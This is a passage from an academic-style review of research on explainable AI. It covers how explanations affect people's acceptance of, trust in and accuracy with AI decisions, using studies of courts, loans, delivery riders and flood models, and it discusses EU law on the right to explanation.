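The same could happen at Eastside. A resident who sees that the river has the larger Shapley value may conclude that she can't go home until the river falls. If she asks what else the model considers, an ordinary chatbot will list the inputs without addressing her conclusion.

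Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that compares what the user wants to know with what the current explanation can show. When the explanation can't answer the user's question, the chatbot says so, explains why the user's conclusion doesn't follow, and offers an explanation that answers the question. It would tell the Eastside resident that Shapley values don't show what would happen if one input changed, and give her the counterfactual about the levee. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation didn't support, both for SHAP values and the curves.

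This is a modest version of what Rohlfing and colleagues call monitoring. Cawsey's EDGE did something similar, but Xuan and colleagues provide much better evidence that checking for misunderstandings helps. Their chatbot can detect a misunderstanding only from what users type, while a person explaining something face to face can also notice a frown or a long silence.

### Whether "it depends" helps a designer

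An objection to this view is that it doesn't help designers decide which explanation to build. If contrastive explanations do well in one study and badly in another, someone who holds the view can attribute both results to context afterwards, but a designer needs to know beforehand which explanation will work.

Several researchers have proposed frameworks for fitting explanations to the people who need them. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) tell designers to ask who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. They divide people into developers, operators (such as doctors), validators (such as auditors) and subjects (such as patients), and match methods to each group. For example, they match developers with methods that trace a network's internal calculations, and the other three groups with counterfactuals.

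This guidance is usable but coarse. The Eastside commander is an operator, the resident is a subject and a later inquiry is a validator, so all three would get a counterfactual under the framework. A controller would also get the same methods during a conflict and when writing the report a day later, unless the designer treated these as separate cases. Dhar and colleagues accept that one person can have several roles. They matched methods to groups using earlier literature and their own reasoning, not a comparison of how well each group did with each method.

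Patel (2026), in *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, a doctoral thesis, starts from the questions people ask. The framework has four steps:

1. Identify and recruit the people who have a stake in the system.
2. Ask them what they want to know, and classify the answers using categories from the social sciences and humanities.
3. Turn the answers into detailed requirements for an explanation.
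4. Look for XAI methods that could meet those requirements.

Patel tried this on a series of crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. The 26 people interviewed included drivers, pedestrians, first responders, lawyers and AI developers. Patel sorted their questions by topic: what the system perceived, how it steered and braked, how it warned the driver and disengaged, and how its designers had trained it. A firefighter might ask why the car didn't recognise a parked fire engine. The explanation could then be required to show what the system detected in the seconds before the crash, and a developer would look for a method that can do this.

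The framework produced requirements and candidate methods from the interviews. It answers the objection better than a table of user types does, because it gives designers a way to find out what their own users need. But the trial tested whether the process works, and a further study would have to test whether the resulting explanations satisfy the people who asked for them. The process also takes a lot of work. A local emergency agency with one employee can't interview 26 people before buying a flood model, so the vendor would have to do the interviews.

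The interviews with controllers and clinicians suggest a simpler rule that designers can apply now, which is to offer an explanation when the advice conflicts with what the user was going to do, and otherwise to keep it unobtrusive. The software needn't know the user's plan, because the user can ask for the explanation. Some controllers proposed a "Why?" button and a few keywords on screen during live work, with full details available for review afterwards.

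Following this rule too closely would be dangerous, because a person and an AI system can agree and both be wrong. If a faulty sensor reports damage to Eastside's levee, and the commander has seen the same reading, the model's advice will match her plan and she will have no reason to ask for an explanation. An explanation would show her that the recommendation depends on that one sensor. For a decision as serious as an evacuation, the screen should show what the recommendation depends on even when nobody asks.

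## What makes people accept an explanation

A commander who already agrees with a flood model may accept any explanation that comes with its advice. Researchers often measure acceptance because they need only a questionnaire to ask people whether they trust the system, like the explanation or would challenge the decision. Recent experiments have found several things that raise acceptance whether or not the decision is right.

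### An unfavourable court decision

Researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports the average ratings on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, while emotional confidence in it averaged 2.72 and 3.60. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

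A general description of how an AI system works lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of its recommendation did, even though the description contains nothing about whether the system was right in a particular case. In the researchers' analysis, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, which suggests that people responded largely to the court's effort to explain. Participants only imagined losing, and someone facing a real eviction might be harder to reassure. Even with an explanation, the average participant leaned slightly towards appealing.

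The outcome may matter more than anything an organisation says about it. In a study by Esch, Fares and colleagues, *AI-Based Decision Making*, 329 people received university course topics and heard that either a lecturer or an AI system had allocated them. The procedure was the same in both cases. People's view of the decision depended on how favourable their topic was, not on who had supposedly chosen it.

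### Penalties for delivery riders

Yang, Lu and Cooke (2025), in *Demystifying AI for the workforce*, tested explanations of a penalty with 1,107 riders for a large Chinese food delivery platform. The explanations were either factual or counterfactual, and either local (about this delivery) or global (about how the system treats deliveries in general). The Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo gives examples, translated here.

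| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual | The delivery was three minutes late, so the rules required a fine |
| Counterfactual | You could have avoided the fine by accepting only orders you could finish on time |
| Local | This delivery was 3 minutes 15 seconds late |
| Global | Late delivery is generally a reason for a fine |

Riders accepted the penalty more readily when the explanation was counterfactual rather than factual, and when it was local rather than global. Combining counterfactual and local explanations lowered acceptance, and a follow-up study with a simpler scenario gave the same results. Yang and colleagues think the combination overloads people, who have to imagine a different course of events while taking in detailed figures. They say it reduces the benefits of each type, which doesn't necessarily mean that riders would have preferred a plain statement of the general rule.

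This raises doubts about the explanation that Wachter and colleagues recommend giving to refused borrowers, because "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" is both local and counterfactual. But it is also one short sentence, and if overload is the problem, the amount of detail probably matters more than combining the two types.

How much people like counterfactuals also depends on the decision being explained. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) asked people which explanation a hypothetical loan applicant would prefer. They chose a ranking of the important factors over a counterfactual when the applicant was successful, but had no significant preference among the three formats offered when the applicant was refused.

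*When AI Becomes Your Boss*, a Journal of Management Studies summary of the rider study, describes a hypothetical rider called Alex whose rating has dropped. The researchers criticise a message full of figures about "latency" and recommend "try to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds" instead. That message is short enough to read at a red light, but it is an instruction that doesn't explain why the rating fell or give Alex any way to notice a mistake.

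The counterfactual about accepting fewer orders has a similar weakness. The rider might also have avoided the fine if the restaurant had cooked faster or the platform had allowed more time. People tend to imagine undoing actions that someone could control, as they did with Mr Bianchi's stop at the bar, so they may accept a counterfactual about the rider's own choice because it blames the rider. Macquarie University's *TMI AI* adds that gig workers have little or no access to human managers, which leaves them few ways to find out whether the blame is fair.

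### Choosing not to look

People who use an AI system to make decisions about others may not want an explanation. For *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers for a private US lender that was issuing real $10,000 loans. An AI system rated one applicant as low risk and another as high risk. Participants could see the ratings and, in many versions of the experiment, an explanation of them. About 80% chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

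Some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others earned $1.00 if the borrower repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports that those whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to look at the ratings but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the applicants' race and gender with an arbitrary detail. (The plan Chan registered in 2025 was to use whether their phone numbers were odd or even.)

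Some participants skipped the explanation because it might have changed their decision. When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised the estimated risk, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two applicants equally, against the AI's advice. A product team that counted clicks would have wrongly concluded that users didn't need the explanation. Other people disapproved of avoiding it. When they could cut the pay of participants who had followed a biased recommendation, they imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

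Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict, and people still undervalued explanations. They said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap was the reason for a "high risk" rating. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation worth more, because they now had grounds to ignore a rating based on the gap. Instead, the amount they offered fell by 25.6%, though it rose by 23.7% when Chan took them through the reasoning. Willingness to pay for an explanation is therefore a poor measure of how much it would help.

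### Feeling that you understand

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

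Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in XAI in 2021. They gave SHAP explanations of individual predictions to 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowdworkers online, none of them technical specialists. Participants also felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding. Many XAI studies therefore ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation when they are likely to be most overconfident, straight after receiving it.

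Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people in South Korea about an AI system they had used. Those who felt they understood the system trusted it more, although trust was more strongly associated with believing it was accurate. Rehman didn't test their understanding, and warns that users may overestimate it.

Even an explanation with no content may persuade people who have little to lose by agreeing. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. When the person had 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason,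 compared with 42% for the rush.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tried this with an AI system in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food and gave a real explanation, an empty one or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones, though with about ten people in each group the study could easily have missed a difference. An empty explanation at Eastside would be "the model recommends evacuation because it has analysed the data for your district". No group in the court experiment read an explanation like this, so we can't tell how much of the rise in trust came from the explanations' content.

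People can also reject a true explanation because they dislike the reason it gives. In Ahn and Alikhani's study, 32 participants thought details such as gender, marriage and age were not useful, necessary or relevant to the AI's decision. If a model does use gender, an explanation that leaves it out would suit these participants better but be less faithful to the model.

### Preferring the less useful explanation

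People's preferences may be a poor guide for designers, because people may not be able to tell which explanations help them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared people's ratings of trust and preference with how well the same people made decisions with an AI system's help. The ratings didn't predict performance, and neither did results from a task in which people only had to predict the AI's answer. That second finding is a reason to be cautious about prediction tests like the one Madumal and colleagues used for their game-playing agent.

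Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, looked at the gap person by person. Their 26 participants either judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 or identified someone's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then the same cases with an AI system, which was right in 10 of them. For half the cases, participants saw feature-based explanations from LIME. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's answer and the correct answer for each.

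| Task | Average accuracy alone | With feature-based explanations | With example-based explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Afterwards, 11 participants preferred the feature-based explanations, 10 preferred the examples and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred the feature-based explanations had done better with the examples.

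These numbers are small, and since examples helped participants in general, most members of any group would probably have done better with them. The participants' comments are more informative. Several liked LIME's highlighted words because they were quick to read and guided their attention, but those same qualities may have made the highlights less useful. Another participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". The examples took more effort, but they showed when the AI had been wrong about similar people, which gave participants a reason to doubt it.

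### What the law requires

European law ties explanation to a person's ability to dispute a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case relied on it. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form she can understand. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that, according to the Court's press release, the explanation must also enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

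This sets a higher standard than acceptance. A plausible story about some other procedure would fail because the explanation must describe the one "actually applied", and a printout of the model would fail because she must understand the explanation. A message that made her feel respected but gave her nothing to check would also fail.

The Court also limited two ways of avoiding the duty. A company that considers the information a trade secret has to submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. And in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role, so an agency can't avoid the duty just because another firm sends the refusal.

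The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has also applied since 20 November 2026. It lets borrowers ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

It is less clear whether the AI Act's right to explanation applies yet, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, in a section on remedies, so a claimant could argue that the right already exists. An organisation could reply that the rules defining a high-risk system don't apply yet. For now, someone refused credit has a firmer claim under the other two laws.

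Complying with any of these laws may still leave people unable to tell whether a decision was wrong. SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods can't show this, because of their mathematics. In the flood model, for example, if the levee sensor reports damage, the levee gets a Shapley value of 25 whether the levee is damaged or the sensor is faulty.

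### Whether fewer challenges are a good result

The fall in people's intention to appeal could be good for them. Appeals cost money and cause months of worry, and someone who learns that a decision was sound is spared a hopeless appeal. People also value a court's respect for its own sake, and a defendant who loses is better off feeling fairly treated than ignored.

One objection to explanations that work by conveying respect is that some decisions are wrong, and such explanations will reassure the people who should appeal as well as those who shouldn't. The organisation that made the decision usually also writes the explanation, and it saves money when people don't complain.

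The number of appeals can't settle this. Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable decisions, of which 20 are wrong. These figures are invented:

| People who appeal | No explanation | Explanation that reassures everyone | Explanation that helps people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of 80 with a correct decision | 48 | 36 | 24 |
| Of 20 with a wrong decision | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 45 | 40 |

Both explanations reduce appeals, and the better one reduces them more. But the reassuring explanation leads three people who should appeal not to, while the better one prompts four more people who should appeal to do so. An experiment can distinguish the two explanations only if it includes both correct and incorrect decisions, so asking people to imagine a single unfavourable ruling isn't enough.

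The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran an experiment for *Credit where credit is due*, published in February 2025, in which participants judged five decisions on credit card applications. The FCA's annex gives a planned sample of 8,860 people. Two of the decisions were correct, one rested on wrong data, one relied too heavily on a single factor and one ignored a relevant factor. The comparison group saw the data the lender held about the applicant, with a warning that the algorithm didn't always use all of it. Other groups saw which data the algorithm had used and how important each item was, and some also saw further information, such as the exact rule.

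In the FCA's research on AI credit decisions, no explanation was best for every kind of error. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, an industry summary, reports that listing the data the AI used made wrong data harder to spot but flawed logic easier to challenge. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) reports that participants still welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. People can therefore become more confident even when they get worse at finding one kind of mistake.

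Discrimination can be particularly hard to spot. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) trained a loan model to be biased against women, either directly or indirectly through attendance at a women's college. Explanations helped people notice the direct bias but not the indirect one. A list of factors that includes "university" is accurate, but a refused applicant has to work out that her university may stand in for her sex.

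She may also need to know why the lender considers university a fair factor. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people deciding whether to contest a decision need to know the system's purpose and how the organisation uses it, as well as how the model weighs its inputs. If the lender has no good justification, telling her so will serve her better, even though it will make her less accepting.

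An evacuation order differs from a loan refusal because the resident can't safely wait for an appeal. If the levee may fail tonight, an honest explanation that persuades her to leave helps her even if it leaves many of her questions unanswered. She can still challenge the decision afterwards if the agency has kept the sensor readings and the model's output from that night.

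## Whether explanations improve human decisions

People can like and trust an explanation without making better decisions. Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by giving people cases with known answers and counting how many they get right. The results are mixed, partly because different experiments make different comparisons.

### What to compare

An experiment can measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, how well people do with the AI's advice, and how well they do with the advice and an explanation of it. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two. Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Overreliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong.

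Suppose officials review 100 past flood warnings, and a flood model is right about 80 of them. These figures are invented:

| Who decides | Correct when the model is right (80 cases) | Correct when the model is wrong (20 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Officials with advice | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| Officials with advice and explanation | 72 | 4 | 76 |

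The officials do better with advice than alone, and better still with an explanation, but following the model every time would have beaten all three. The explanation hasn't helped them tell good advice from bad. It makes them agree with the model more often whether it is right or wrong, and they correct only 4 of its 20 mistakes, compared with 8 when they get advice without an explanation. Their total rises only because the model is usually right. If the model were right in only 60 cases and the officials responded at the same rates, they would get 64 right with advice and 62 with an explanation, compared with 70 alone.

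*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations improved people's performance but the AI would have done better alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87.0%. In another, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with help, while the AI was off by $200,000. Where the law requires a person to decide, this improvement is still worthwhile. But these studies can't show that people knew when to disagree with the AI.

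### Explanations that increase agreement

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which people and the AI were about equally good. Crowdworkers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the LSAT questions correctly. The team recruited 1,626 people, and after screening, about 100 people completed each version of each task.

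Every participant who had help from the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either highlighted words chosen by LIME or a phrase chosen by a researcher. For the LSAT questions, it was a short argument based on a test-preparation book.

People got 89% of the beer reviews right when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. People with AI help achieved this complementary performance, doing better than either people or the AI alone, in all three tasks. But explanations didn't significantly improve on it. When LIME's highlights supported the AI's answer, people got 88% of the reviews right (*p* = 0.24 for the difference).

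Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In the beer and LSAT tasks, this improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. In the book review task, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

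The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the AI's low-confidence recommendations less often, but they did not become more accurate overall, because accuracy also depended on rejecting the right ones.

These results show that explanations helped little when people already saw a confidence score. Every group with AI help saw that score, so the results leave open whether explanations would help people given only a recommendation.

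A fluent explanation can also make people more confident in a worse answer. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, people labeled articles before and after seeing a language model's suggestion and explanation. When the model's suggestion differed completely from the reference labels, people's agreement with those labels fell from 26% to 18%. These articles were evidently hard to classify, since people had mostly disagreed with the reference labels beforehand. Across all the articles, people's average confidence rose after they saw the model's suggestion and explanation.

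### Explanations that people can check

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than they think it is worth. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

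In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes but reduced it in the largest (50 by 50 squares). Checking the path was much less work than finding one in the largest maze, but only slightly less work in a small one.

The format of the explanation also affected how often people accepted wrong answers. When the researchers wrote the path out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted them more often than with the highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, 114 people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

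Overreliance is therefore not inevitable, but a path through a maze is an unusual explanation because it proves the answer. Anyone can check the path without knowing how the AI found the answer. The researchers had also drawn the path themselves.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, turn this into a general rule. They argue that explanations can produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's recommendation. For this purpose they consider faithfulness largely irrelevant, though they accept that it may matter for finding faults in a model. They sorted 29 decision tasks from earlier studies:

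| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Did people and AI together beat both alone? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, already knowing the results. The five successful tasks, which are mazes and factual or multiple-choice questions, also all have definite answers, whereas many of the others ask people to predict something uncertain, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

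If a model predicts that Eastside's levee will fail tonight, nobody can verify the prediction before the night is over, but people can check the information behind it, such as a reading from the levee sensor. Faithfulness matters a great deal for this kind of check, because people learn little about the flood score from inspecting the levee if the model never used the sensor. It matters less for a maze path, which is useful however the AI found it.

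### Averages across many experiments

The most comprehensive evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports 370 comparisons, each expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

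| Person and AI together, compared with | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Whether people and an AI together did better than either alone depended heavily on which of them was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same screen design and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. When judging hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds in pictures, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging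 when to trust the AI.

Experiments with explanations did not have significantly better results than experiments without them. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations. That conclusion seems too strong, because the analysis averages explanations people can check with explanations they can't. The experiments also differed in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that an explanation's effect depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

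Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that it may matter whether participants learn the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people had explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31). They tended to do better when people had both (*g* = 0.3), but this estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

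Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but none of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback. The analysis also measures whether people and the AI together did better than either alone, which can happen even if the explanation doesn't help. For example, Bansal and colleagues gave people feedback after every review, and people working with the AI beat it just as well when they saw only a confidence score as when they also saw an explanation.

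Disaster managers rarely get good feedback on their decisions. A commander may order only a few evacuations in a career, and if the levee holds, she can't tell whether the risk was low or the town was lucky.

### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

The same kind of explanation can fail in one task and succeed in another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. The first used visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The 27 participants answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, then after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanations made them more confident but not more accurate. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence at the same three points,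 on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81.

In the second experiment, 100 students worked on ten of these puzzles in five groups of 20. One group had no help. The others saw an AI's answers, which were right for six of the ten puzzles, and three of those groups also saw information such as a language model's written explanation or the probability the AI gave to each option. In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions, again with an AI that was right on six.

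| Information shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles: agreed when the AI was right | Puzzles: corrected the AI when it was wrong | LSAT: agreed when the AI was right | LSAT: corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

For the puzzles, people seem to have corrected more than twice as many mistakes when they saw probabilities as when they saw explanations. But the difference among the four groups with AI help was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055), and each percentage is based on only about 80 chances to correct a mistake. The two groups also had different AI systems, so one group may have had easier mistakes to catch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the explanations and the answers they supported, while DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle, produced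 the probabilities and the answers that went with them.

The LSAT results are much more favourable to explanations. Students who saw the language model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers, 55.5% for those who saw explanations written by experts, and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. Only the students who saw the model's explanations beat the model's own score of 60%, partly because they corrected it more often.

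Cohen and colleagues did not include an LSAT group without AI help, so they can't show complementary performance directly. It is still likely, because students who saw the AI's answers without explanations scored only 48.5%. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so one of them may be a copying mistake. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

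The results may differ between the tasks because explanations of LSAT answers are easier to check. A reader can compare a written argument with the wording of an LSAT question and notice a gap in the reasoning, but a verbal description of rotating shapes is hard to match to a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, though the experiments also used different AI models and explanations. Probabilities were less useful for the LSAT questions because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

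The LSAT result also differs from what Bansal and colleagues found with the same kind of question. In their study, participants always saw a confidence score, and the explanations came from experts instead of a language model. Cohen and colleagues reused those expert explanations, and students did much worse with them than with the language model's. Explanations from newer models may therefore be more useful than most of the earlier research suggests.

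### How much an explanation could help

An explanation can't improve decisions much if people already use the available information well. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) show how to estimate the possible improvement before running an experiment. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how every combination of inputs relates to the outcome and always chooses the action with the best expected result.

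Suppose 30% of the districts that a flood model assesses later flood. An official who knows only this figure does best by predicting "no flood" every time, and is right 70% of the time. Suppose an ideal decision-maker who also has the river and levee data would be right 90% of the time. The data can then improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. If officials with the data and the model's recommendation are right 85% of the time, an explanation can add no more than 5 points. If the explanation raises their accuracy to 87%, it has added 2 points.

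For the ideal decision-maker, an explanation adds nothing. A program computes it from the model's inputs and output, so it contains nothing that someone with perfect reasoning couldn't work out from them. Guo and colleagues express this as

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

where *R* is the ideal decision-maker's expected result, *X* is the inputs, *Ŷ* is the model's output and *Z* is the explanation. Explanations can help real people because real people miss things. An explanation may state useful information in a form they can use, or draw their attention to something in the data. It may also tell them something new if they couldn't see the model's inputs, as when a commander learns what a sensor reported. But it won't improve the decision if they have already used that information or don't know what to do with it.

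Guo and colleagues applied this analysis to an experiment on fake hotel reviews and to Bansal and colleagues' experiments on beer and book reviews. The table shows how much each explanation changed people's accuracy.

| Task and explanation | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews: words highlighted by LIME | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake reviews: similar examples | +8 | 4 to 11 |
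| Fake reviews: words highlighted at random | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews: explanation of the AI's answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Beer reviews: explanation of the AI's answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews: explanation of both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |

Without an explanation, people were poor at spotting fake reviews. Their decisions captured only about a fifth of the useful information an ideal decision-maker could have drawn from the text. For the beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment.

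The random highlights carried no information about whether a review was fake, yet accuracy rose by 7 points with them, compared with 10 points with LIME's. People probably followed the AI more readily when its advice came with anything that looked like a reason, and this raised their accuracy because the AI was much better at the task than they were. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone understood the explanation. At most, about 3 of the 10 points come from what LIME highlighted, and the intervals overlap enough that even that is uncertain.

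Guo and colleagues also dispute Fok and Weld's proposed rule. An explanation that shows that a model is unreliable can improve a decision by making people use their own knowledge, even if it doesn't let them verify the answer. This is a fair objection to the idea that explanations are useful only if they let people verify the answer. The results on fake reviews don't refute the narrower claim about complementary performance, though, because in the studies of that task that Bansal and colleagues list, people with help remained more than 10 points below the AI.

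### Fairness in parole decisions

Explanations might make decisions fairer without making them more accurate. In Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, 48 Americans with no special expertise decided whether to grant candidates parole, using profiles adapted from real criminal records. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was between black and white candidates. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which were right half the time, and generated the charts from random numbers.

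Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, which is unsurprising because neither the advice nor the charts contained useful information. The charts didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. But the gap between people's accuracy for black and white candidates shrank, as did the gap for male and female candidates, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

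A simpler explanation is that participants made a different number of decisions in each condition: 8 alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. With 8 decisions, each group has only four candidates, so one extra mistake changes the gap by 25 points. The last column below shows the calculated average gap for someone who has no bias and is right 60% of the time.

| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
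|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

The gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the rate expected from chance. Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions in a simulation they ran beforehand, but that finding is hard to reconcile with the calculation.

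Another apparent improvement has the same weakness. On average, 45% of a person's parole refusals were correct when they decided alone, compared with 63% when they had the charts. But half the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who is right 60% of the time overall must be right in more than half of their refusals. The 45% is probably an artifact of averaging over people who refused parole only once or twice, or never. A fair test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition.

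### From crowdworkers to professionals

Most participants in these experiments, like those who judged disaster damage from satellite images, were crowdworkers or students, who may not read explanations as carefully as someone responsible for a real decision. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted online whether university students would drop out. They spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people tested missed it.

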